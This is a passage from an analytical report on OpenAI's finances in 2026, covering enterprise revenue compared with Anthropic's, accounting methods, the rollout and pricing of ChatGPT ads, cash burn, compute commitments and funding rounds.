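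Dresser supported the strategy by saying that enterprise revenue was more than 40% of the total and on track to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026. She also said that developers were sending and receiving more than 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI's service. She gave no revenue figure for Frontier, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from that platform and how much from Codex or ordinary ChatGPT seats.

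Codex had three million weekly users by then, up from more than two million in mid-March. Since July OpenAI has reported Codex together with ChatGPT Work, and the combined total includes people who use the free app, so it is a poor guide to business sales.

### Did business customers reach half of revenue?

| Period | Business share of revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | Friar, to the Associated Press |
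| Start of 2026 | About 40% | Friar, to shareholders |
| April 2026 | 40% or slightly more | Friar and Dresser |
| August 2026 | More than half | Friar, to shareholders |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About half | Friar, in a November interview |

OpenAI's executives supplied every figure in the table, and the company has not published accounts that outsiders could check them against. CNBC reported the August statement, and 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) relayed it in Chinese. The Chinese press got the November figure from the Wall Street Journal, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

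Friar's last two statements do not quite match. If business customers were already ahead in August and their spending was growing faster, they should have been further ahead by the end of September. She may have been rounding in November.

Reports also disagree about OpenAI's growth in July. 凤凰网 wrote that consumer revenue rose 20% that month and enterprise revenue 32%. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, another Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, gives 20% as the growth of OpenAI's total run rate, which would mean consumer revenue grew only about 10%. Enterprise revenue grew faster than consumer revenue in both accounts.

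The November figures are consistent with one another. Friar said that enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue had risen 20%, while total revenue grew by nearly half, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. If business customers paid $2.5 billion in the second quarter and everyone else paid $4.2 billion, doubling the first amount and adding 20% to the second gives about $5 billion each, or $10 billion in total.

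By the same calculation, business customers provided only about 37% of revenue in the second quarter. Rounding could raise that to 40% or a little more, but the share had clearly changed little since January. Simo's refocus of March 2026 therefore had little visible effect on OpenAI's sources of revenue until July.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work on 9 July and cut its prices the same month. A Bloomberg story, reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), credited the stronger quarter to new models, "aggressive price cuts" and agents. Friar mentioned coding and cybersecurity products and the assistants called dots. She also said that products for small and medium-sized businesses had grown more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

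The refocus may have made these releases possible by giving coding and office products more staff and compute. But a better model at a lower price would probably have attracted business customers even if OpenAI had kept Sora.

### How OpenAI compares with Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, is dated 26 October. A week later, Anthropic added results through September. OpenAI has not filed one, so its figures come from Friar and from people who described its finances to reporters.

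| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI's as a percentage of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 120% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 58% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 59% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the spring, while OpenAI was reorganising to compete with it. In April Luke Emberson, a researcher at the non-profit Epoch AI, had told O'Brien that the two companies' revenues were "likely quite close" and that Anthropic would soon pass OpenAI if the trends continued.

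OpenAI and Anthropic grew at almost the same rate during the summer, 49% and 47% respectively. OpenAI was no longer growing more slowly than Anthropic, but the gap between them widened from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this was the first quarter in which Anthropic added fewer dollars than in the previous one. Anthropic added $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion in the second quarter, while OpenAI added $3.3 billion.

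In business sales alone, however, OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic, though it was still far behind at the end of September. Morningstar puts enterprise customers at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which would be $9.2 billion in the second quarter and $13.6 billion in the third. OpenAI's business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5.0 billion over the same period, or from 27% of Anthropic's estimated business revenue to 37%.

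### What a $100 sale adds to revenue

These comparisons depend on how each company counts sales through cloud providers. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue (gross accounting), while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales (net accounting).

When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, OpenAI counts about 20 cents of each dollar as revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic counts the full dollar when a cloud provider sells Claude, so the difference can be far larger than a typical sales commission.

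American accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on which company counts as the seller. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test includes who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the seller and the cloud provider as a distributor, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the seller on Azure.

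OpenAI's reported revenue depends heavily on how it is calculated. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that the company's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that OpenAI had calculated that figure by Anthropic's method because investors wanted a direct comparison. By OpenAI's usual method, the figure was $50 billion.

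Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a Reuters source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn*. Sacra estimates that the figure reached $80 billion by the end of October. Counted the same way, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues were therefore much closer in September than their reported figures were.

The net figure is more useful for judging whether the turn to business customers has helped OpenAI's finances. Microsoft and other partners keep the extra $20 billion in the gross figure, so OpenAI can't use it to pay for chips or staff. The gross figure is a better measure of how much customers spend on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI prepared it for investors while raising money and has not published the calculation.

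### Did Anthropic overstate its revenue by $8 billion?

On 12 April 2026, four days after her public note, Dresser sent staff a much blunter memo. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just passed $30 billion. Dresser wrote that Anthropic's accounting "makes revenue look bigger than it is" and overstated it by about $8 billion, according to Gizmodo's summary of The Verge's report. She objected to how Anthropic counted money it had to share with Amazon and Google.

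Her adjustment would have cut Anthropic's figure by 27%, to $22 billion. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue annualizes to about $23 billion, so the dispute affected which company seemed to be ahead.

Dresser was right that Anthropic's method produces a larger number than OpenAI's would, but her estimate of the difference, $8 billion, is harder to support. If cloud providers kept 20 cents of each dollar, Anthropic would have needed $40 billion of cloud sales for their share to reach $8 billion, and its whole run rate was $30 billion. If they kept 50 cents, $16 billion of cloud sales would have been enough. Her estimate is therefore right only if providers kept a large share of the revenue from a large part of Anthropic's business.

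Anthropic's later results allow a rough check. In the second quarter it had revenue of $11.6 billion, spent about $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure, and reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.2 billion, or 19% of revenue. That leaves about $3.8 billion for all other costs, including the cloud providers' share of revenue but excluding stock-based pay. If the providers had received 27% of revenue, or $3.1 billion, Anthropic would have had only $0.7 billion for cash salaries, marketing and everything else.

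In the third quarter, Anthropic had about $4.5 billion left for other costs after compute and adjusted profit. Dresser's estimate of 27% of revenue would have used up nearly all of that, so the true proportion must have been lower by the summer. She could still have been right about April if Anthropic relied more heavily on cloud sales then, but the second-quarter figures make that seem unlikely.

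"Overstated" is also a loaded word for a method that accounting rules permit. By September OpenAI was itself giving investors a figure calculated by the method Dresser had criticised. Her adjustment would also no longer change which company was ahead, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would still be $12.4 billion after a 27% reduction, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

### What outside measures add

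There is little independent evidence on business adoption, and most of it predates OpenAI's summer growth. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at 40% from a November 2025 survey of 495 US decision-makers. The survey excludes customers in other countries and predates the refocus, so it describes OpenAI's starting position better than its progress.

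Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, is more recent. In the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra. This suggests OpenAI's lower prices were attracting developers. But OpenRouter warns that token counts don't directly measure users or spending, and a cheap model can process many more tokens than an expensive one while bringing in less revenue. The ranking also excludes large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Azure.

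Records of company card payments can show which businesses have started or stopped paying for each product. But large customers often pay by invoice or through their cloud provider, so these records are better for tracking small firms than for measuring the contracts that bring in most of the money.

Anthropic earned 74% of its revenue from about 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and the rest from about 40 million smaller customers. OpenAI has not published a comparable breakdown for the 2.5 million businesses that use its products.

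### New routes to customers

OpenAI also found it harder than Anthropic to reach companies through the cloud providers those companies already used. In her April memo, Dresser complained that the partnership with Microsoft had limited OpenAI's ability to "meet enterprises where they are". She called demand through Bedrock, Amazon's service for buying AI models, "frankly staggering". OpenAI and Amazon had announced their deal only in late February.

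Friar similarly said in November that the Azure contract had held OpenAI back and that Anthropic's success had shown her how powerful sales through other clouds could be, according to 杨. She expected those sales to give OpenAI a strong boost in 2027. If she is right, OpenAI had received little of the benefit by the time its revenue was split evenly between businesses and consumers.

By December OpenAI had widened its agreements with Amazon and with Salesforce, the business software company that owns Slack. The agreements give OpenAI more ways to reach customers, but neither partner has chosen it over Anthropic. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, and Salesforce has a stake in Anthropic that Sacra values at about $5 billion.

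OpenAI also reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a code editor that competes with Codex. In April, Dresser had listed Cursor among the existing customers whose business was growing. Cutting it off might have pushed some programmers towards Codex, but OpenAI would have lost the income from everyone who stayed with Cursor. Cursor could also direct more work to Anthropic or to its own Composer 2.5 model, which it built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Supplying a competitor makes sense if OpenAI cares more about paid use of its models than about which app people use.

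### Customers who can switch back

Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new model comes out. This helped OpenAI over the summer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on Claude models that users disliked, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

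Some customers also move because their supplier has become a competitor. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, had shifted much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers. OpenAI risks losing customers for the same reason as it extends ChatGPT Work into more kinds of office work.

In December OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, but that figure was already two months out of date. The company's total run rate had been flat since that quarter, so business revenue cannot have kept growing at anything like that pace unless consumer revenue fell. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 for the flat run rate. One early tester praised the model's ability to operate a computer but still recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding,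 which was how Anthropic had first won over business customers.

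## How does OpenAI earn money from people who do not pay?

OpenAI earns money from free users mainly by showing them ads, which it began testing in the United States in February 2026. Just before the holiday shopping season, annualized ad revenue was $2 billion, about 4% of the company's total. OpenAI had also planned to take a fee when people bought goods inside ChatGPT, but it had largely dropped that plan by March.

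### How many people pay

According to Friar's figures from April 2026, about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, or 45 million of 900 million. The December figures, 100 million subscribers among 1.2 billion weekly users, give 8.3%. Comparing the two percentages exaggerates the growth, because Friar's 5% is close to the share for consumer plans alone, while the December total also includes business subscriptions. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) notes this wider coverage, relaying a Business Insider report.

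OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in late February, gives a fairer starting point. The company then had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, for a total of 59 million out of 900 million users, or 6.6%. From that starting point, the number of people paying rose by about 70% in nine months, and the number not paying rose from about 840 million to 1.1 billion.

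OpenAI also shows ads to paying users on its cheapest plan, ChatGPT Go. At the start of 2026, the company forecast that Go would grow about 36-fold during the year, to 112 million subscribers, while the $20 Plus plan would shrink by 80%, to about 9 million, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. Those figures imply that OpenAI began the year with about 45 million Plus subscribers and 3 million Go subscribers, who would have paid about $925 million a month in total at US prices.

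After the shift, the two plans would bring in between $740 million and $1.08 billion a month, depending on how many Go subscribers pay the US price of $8 and how many pay about $5, as they do in India. OpenAI would have two and a half times as many subscribers for roughly the same revenue, so the shift made sense only if ads brought in more. In early December, the number of subscribers, even including business accounts, was still about 20 million short of the 122 million consumer subscribers in the forecast.

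### From "last resort" to launch

Altman was slow to accept advertising. At Harvard in May 2024, he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and ads a "last resort" for OpenAI. By late 2025 the company was preparing to sell ads, but the "code red" delayed the work.

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would start testing ads within weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to OpenAI's wish to diversify its income before a possible IPO. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo set out five principles, including that ads would not influence answers and that OpenAI would never sell users' data to advertisers.

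Her promise about answers responded to a worry from December 2025, when, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, reports suggested that OpenAI's models might prioritize sponsored content in ChatGPT's replies.

### How ads appear in ChatGPT

The test opened on 9 February to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's ad system looks for an ad to place under ChatGPT's answer by comparing the ads companies have submitted with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has reacted to before. If several ads fit, the most relevant one appears first. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone researching recipes, who might see an ad for meal kits or grocery delivery. OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer.

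OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who its systems predict are under 18. It also keeps ads out of conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. In the early weeks, about 85% of Free and Go users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026), a secondhand summary.

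Users can dismiss an ad, find out why they saw it, delete their ad data or turn off personalisation. People on the Free plan can also turn off ads altogether in exchange for fewer free messages a day. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, did not have this option at launch and had to upgrade to Plus to avoid ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that OpenAI has promised always to keep an ad-free paid plan but has not ruled out ads on other paid plans.

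Advertisers cannot read chats or see personal details. At launch they received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. By August OpenAI had added a pixel and a "Conversions API", which advertisers generally use to report when someone who saw an ad goes on to buy. It had also added "custom audiences", the ad industry's term for targeting chosen groups, such as a shop's existing customers.

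These tools send information from advertisers to OpenAI, so they don't break the promise to keep conversations private from advertisers. But they let OpenAI learn what a user does after leaving ChatGPT, which the privacy principle doesn't cover. They are also in tension with OpenAI's statement in February that it would have guardrails against narrow targeting.

### What advertisers pay

At first OpenAI sold ads through its own sales staff, agencies and partners, which kept small companies out. The Full Stack (2026), a marketing newsletter, reported that on 5 May OpenAI dropped its $50,000 minimum spend. From then on, any US advertiser could set its own budget through a self-service site and pay $3 to $5 per click.

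Advertisers could also pay for views. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the price of a thousand views had fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks. At $25, OpenAI needs 40 billion views to earn $1 billion, compared with just under 17 billion at $60.

Charging for clicks shifts the risk from the advertiser to OpenAI. If a click costs $4, OpenAI needs six or seven clicks per thousand views to earn $25. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or for another result, such as a sale.

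It is less clear whether the ads work. Days before OpenAI celebrated its first $1 billion in annualized ad revenue, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI responded to such doubts with selected examples, including an online shop whose campaigns returned three dollars in sales for every dollar spent over 28 days. One good result is weak evidence that the ads work for the typical advertiser. The growing number of advertisers is better evidence, though many may still be experimenting.

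### From $100 million to $3 billion

| Date in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | More than $100 million | CNBC, relayed by Mobile Marketing Reads |
| 31 August | $1 billion | OpenAI |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | Friar |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | Friar |

The March figure came from more than 600 advertisers, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. That is about $167,000 a year each. By August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers. If there were 20,000, they spent an average of $50,000 a year, so the growth came from more advertisers rather than larger budgets. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says small and medium-sized businesses had become a "material share" of sales. By then, ads were available in more than 40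 countries.

Friar gave the last figure in the table, an annualized $3 billion, at an Axios event on 3 December. It needs the most care because OpenAI calculated it from a single day's ad revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). That day was Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the American year. The figure implies that OpenAI took in about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, compared with about $5.5 million on an ordinary day at the earlier rate of $2 billion.

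Shops spend more on ads around Cyber Monday because people are ready to buy, and competition for ad space pushes prices up. Multiplying that day's revenue by 365 assumes that every day earns as much. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) made the same objection and suggested waiting for figures from after the holidays. Some of the increase may last, since the business had already doubled between August and November.

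OpenAI's total annualized revenue is about $50 billion, so $3 billion is 6% of the total and $2 billion is 4%. The share on a normal day is probably closer to 4%.

Ad revenue for the whole of 2026 will be much smaller than either rate. If ads ran at an annual rate of $100 million through March, $1 billion from April to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, the year's total would be only about $1.2 billion. Even that estimate is generous, because it applies each milestone to the months before OpenAI reached it. In April OpenAI was telling investors to expect $2.5 billion, according to a source who spoke to Mills. OpenAI reached the $1 billion rate only at the end of August, too late to make up for lower sales in the first eight months, although EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* said in its headline that the result put the 2026 target "within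 closer reach".

The same investor presentations projected far more for later years: $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, called the August announcement "thirsty". Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, thought Altman hoped to repeat that rise but denied that OpenAI's story was the same.

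### Why shopping inside ChatGPT did not last

Instant Checkout was OpenAI's other way of earning from people without a subscription. It opened in the United States in late September 2025, starting with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. A user who asked for, say, a birthday present under $50 got a list of products, some with a buy button. The user confirmed the address and payment details without leaving the chat, and ChatGPT passed the order to the shop, which charged the customer and sent the goods.

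The shop paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale, while the user paid nothing extra. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT recommended. It did not announce the rate.

By March 2026, OpenAI had limited its shopping feature to browsing and left purchases to the shops. The timing suggests that it dropped Instant Checkout in the same search for side projects to cut that ended Sora. Instant Checkout was also a hard way to make money. If the fee were 3%, OpenAI would earn $3 from a $100 sale, about the same as the lowest reported price for a single ad click. Advertisers pay for a click even if the person buys nothing, and OpenAI doesn't have to connect its software to each shop's orders and payments.

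OpenAI therefore kept product comparison, the part of shopping that suits advertising. A company that sells tents has reason to advertise to someone comparing tents in ChatGPT, regardless of who handles the payment.

### Do ads conflict with selling to businesses?

OpenAI presents advertising as a way to pay for the free service. In Davos in January, Friar said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). The free service also helps OpenAI sell to employers. The business and education plans don't carry ads, so employers have no direct reason to object to them.

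So far, ads pay for only part of the free service. Ad revenue of $2 billion spread over 1.1 billion free users is about $1.80 per user a year, which would not cover even a low cost of $3 per user. A standard business seat at $25 a month brings in $300 a year, as much as ads shown to about 165 free users, and agents can add considerably to that.

Advertising also takes managers' attention and staff. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* wrote that ads had at times seemed "an afterthought" beside the competition with Anthropic, before OpenAI hired from Meta, cut prices and released several new tools for advertisers. These steps show that OpenAI had not stopped caring about consumers. Friar said in December that investors' second-largest concern, after trust, was how OpenAI would make money from its huge consumer audience.

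Long-term forecasts suggest that advertising could outgrow OpenAI's sales to businesses. The company projected $100 billion from ads in 2030, while a separate set of forecasts put business sales that year at $70 billion. In 2026, ads supported the turn to business customers without competing with it much. If both forecasts came true, OpenAI would have to decide which customers came first when chips were short.

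### Trust and longer conversations

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, objected to the ads in a New York Times essay that February. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they assumed it was not trying to sell them anything. Ads that drew on those conversations, she wrote, could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that the need for revenue would lead the company to weaken those principles.

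OpenAI responds that its own measurements show no harm. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said people rarely dismissed ads. It has not published the measurements. It made them less than seven weeks into a test in which most users saw no ad on a given day, so they cannot show how people will feel after several years of ads.

Critics of advertising also worry that it rewards a company for keeping people online. OpenAI promised in January that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would put trust ahead of revenue. That promise became harder to keep once the company ranked revenue above user numbers in December. When the price of a view falls by more than half, OpenAI needs more than twice as many views to earn the same amount. It can get them from new users and new countries, but longer conversations would also add views.

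OpenAI has less incentive than a social network to maximize the time people spend on its product, because every extra answer uses compute. It limits free messages for that reason. Charging advertisers by the click weakens the incentive further, because a long chat in which nobody clicks earns nothing. But it also gives OpenAI a reason to steer conversations towards things people can buy. A promise about time spent doesn't cover that, and the promise that ads won't influence answers covers it only if OpenAI also keeps its advertising targets away from the people who train the model.

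## How much money does OpenAI need, and how has that shaped its choices?

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In July it forecast that it would burn $278 billion over the five years to the end of 2030. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it is unlikely to run out soon. But it has agreed to buy far more compute than its present sales can pay for, and the plan works only if investors and lenders keep funding it in the expectation of rapid growth. By December 2026 that growth had stalled, and Brockman told staff to put revenue first.

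### Income, cash burn and funding since 2025

The firmest figures are for 2025, because they come from audited accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports them from leaked documents that the Financial Times also verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its expenses to Microsoft alone were $17.2 billion, more than its entire revenue.

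OpenAI's cash burn was only about $8 billion in the year it became a for-profit company, so its widely quoted net loss of $38.5 billion is a poor guide to how much cash it needs. The net loss includes a $41.55 billion accounting charge on investors' convertible stakes and warrants. The loss from operations was $20.9 billion. An operating loss can be much larger than cash burn because it includes shares given to staff, which use no cash, and unpaid bills. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

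Most figures for 2026 come from unnamed sources. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported the higher cash burn, and 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026) summarised its figures in Chinese. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) combined them with Financial Times reporting on OpenAI's losses. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) relayed the Financial Times's account of the latest funding round.

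| Item | Amount | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Zitron | Audited accounts, leaked |
| Revenue, first and second quarters of 2026 | $5.7 billion and $6.7 billion | Sacra | Outside research firm |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | 杨 | The Information's reporting |
| Revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | Dina | Company forecast, leaked |
| Revenue, 2027 | $105 billion | Dina | Company forecast, leaked |
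| Cash burn, 2025 | $8 billion | 杨 | The Information's reporting |
| Cash burn, first quarter of 2026 | $3.7 billion | 杨 | The Information's reporting |
| Cash burn, 2026, as forecast in February | $25 billion | 杨 | Company forecast, leaked |
| Cash burn, 2026, as forecast by December | $45 billion | The Information | Company forecast, leaked |
| Cash burn, 2027 | $40 billion | The Information | Company forecast, leaked |
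| Funding round, March 2026 | $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion | OpenAI | Announced; partly conditional |
| Funding round, autumn 2026 | About $11 billion secured of $20 billion sought, at $1.25 trillion | Faisal | Financial Times sources |
| Cash, end of September 2026 | More than $100 billion | 杨 | The Information's reporting |
| "On its balance sheet", December 2026 | $130 billion | Forlini | One unnamed source |

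The last two rows may describe different things. A balance sheet lists everything a company owns, including equipment and stakes in other businesses, so the $130 billion may not all be cash. At the rate of cash burn forecast for 2027, $100 billion would last two and a half years.

### How the cash burn grew

In September 2025 OpenAI told investors that it might spend $115 billion through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously expected (Fortune, 2025, citing The Information). That figure must be cash burn rather than total spending, because the same forecast put 2025 at just over $8 billion, while OpenAI's costs that year reached $34 billion. By May 2026 the company projected a burn of about $305 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the July forecast of $278 billion was therefore an improvement.

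The forecast for cash burn in 2026 alone then rose by $20 billion. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other three, or nearly $14 billion each. Its revenue forecast also rose by about $5 billion over the same months, so its planned spending must have risen by roughly $25 billion since February. According to 杨's summary, the main causes are compute contracts and hardware work, including a custom chip code-named Jalapeño and the consumer device.

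OpenAI had no immediate shortage of cash when Simo attacked "side quests" and Altman closed Sora in 2026. It was burning less than $4 billion a quarter, and it closed its $122 billion round a week after the Sora announcement. Disappointing sales are a more likely financial cause of the refocus than a cash shortage. ChatGPT had missed an internal target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the company missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*.

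### What OpenAI promised to spend on compute

In September 2025, OpenAI still expected to spend a little more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. Two months later, after a series of deals with chip makers and cloud companies, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years (quoted in Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*).

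The investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion of annual revenue could make such large promises. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, according to Ma (2025). Revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion in the audited accounts, close to Gerstner's figure. Altman may have been thinking of the annualized run rate, which he expected to pass $20 billion by December.

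In February 2026 OpenAI began telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. This was less than Altman's $1.4 trillion, but it also covered a shorter period. The July presentation, which OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. That is 43% above the February figure, although Stan warned that "infrastructure" may include costs that February's "compute" left out. If OpenAI had spread Altman's $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, it would have spent $875 billion in the first five, so by July it was planning to spend at almost the pace he had announced in 2025.

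OpenAI's payments under these contracts fall due over many years, mostly as data centres open. Its reported contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over about five years, and it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The original Amazon contract was for $38 billion over seven years, with all the capacity due by the end of 2026. In an outside estimate based on announced deals, the venture capitalist Tunguz put OpenAI's commitments at $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035. If payments were spread evenly, OpenAI would owe Amazon about $5.4 billion a year and Oracle about $60 billion a year. The Oracle payments alone would exceed OpenAI's 2026 revenue.

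OpenAI's ability to pay depends heavily on meeting its sales forecasts. According to the July presentation, it expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. It later forecast $105 billion for 2027. If revenue grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, the total from 2026 through 2030 would be about $880 billion. If revenue fell 20% short every year, OpenAI would take in $176 billion less, and its total cash burn would rise from $278 billion to about $454 billion unless it cut spending.

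### Why Oracle and Nvidia are exposed

Stan explained that OpenAI's planned spending on compute could rise while its forecast cash burn fell because partners pay for much of the construction. Oracle borrows money to build data centres and recovers it over the following years by charging OpenAI to use them. If OpenAI paid late or needed less capacity, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would have to find other customers for the machines.

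The price of insurance against Oracle failing to repay its debts reached a record on 4 December 2026 as worries about OpenAI's finances grew, according to a Reuters report relayed by 虎嗅网. Oracle had earlier stressed that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract.

Nvidia both supplies OpenAI and invests in it. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more*. OpenAI could use that money to buy Nvidia's chips, and The Decoder described the arrangement as circular financing. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in the March 2026 round. 虎嗅网 reported that Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI is renting.

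The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper for OpenAI, because lenders can turn to Nvidia if OpenAI can't pay. But Nvidia would then have to pay those lenders just as it lost chip sales to a large customer and much of the value of its investment in OpenAI.

Shareholders in OpenAI's partners benefited from its promises long before it had paid for most of the computing. Oracle's market value rose by $244 billion after it announced its deal. AMD's share price rose nearly 24% in a day, even though the chip maker had offered OpenAI warrants to buy up to 10% of its shares at one cent each. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman defended the deals at the end of October 2025 as "a forward bet" that revenue would keep growing.

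Nvidia's shares fell 8% on 4 December 2026 after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12%. A difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before also contributed to the falls.

### From $122 billion to a struggle for $20 billion

OpenAI's March 2026 round valued the company at $852 billion, including the new money, so investors in the round were buying about 14% of it. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Together, the three provided 90% of the round, and Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power.

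Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI could therefore rely on at most $87 billion of the $122 billion when the round closed. The condition gave OpenAI another reason to go public, since an IPO would bring in Amazon's money as well as whatever new shareholders paid.

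In September OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less willing this time. Some reduced their planned investments as an end-of-October deadline arrived, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo. OpenAI lowered its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion.

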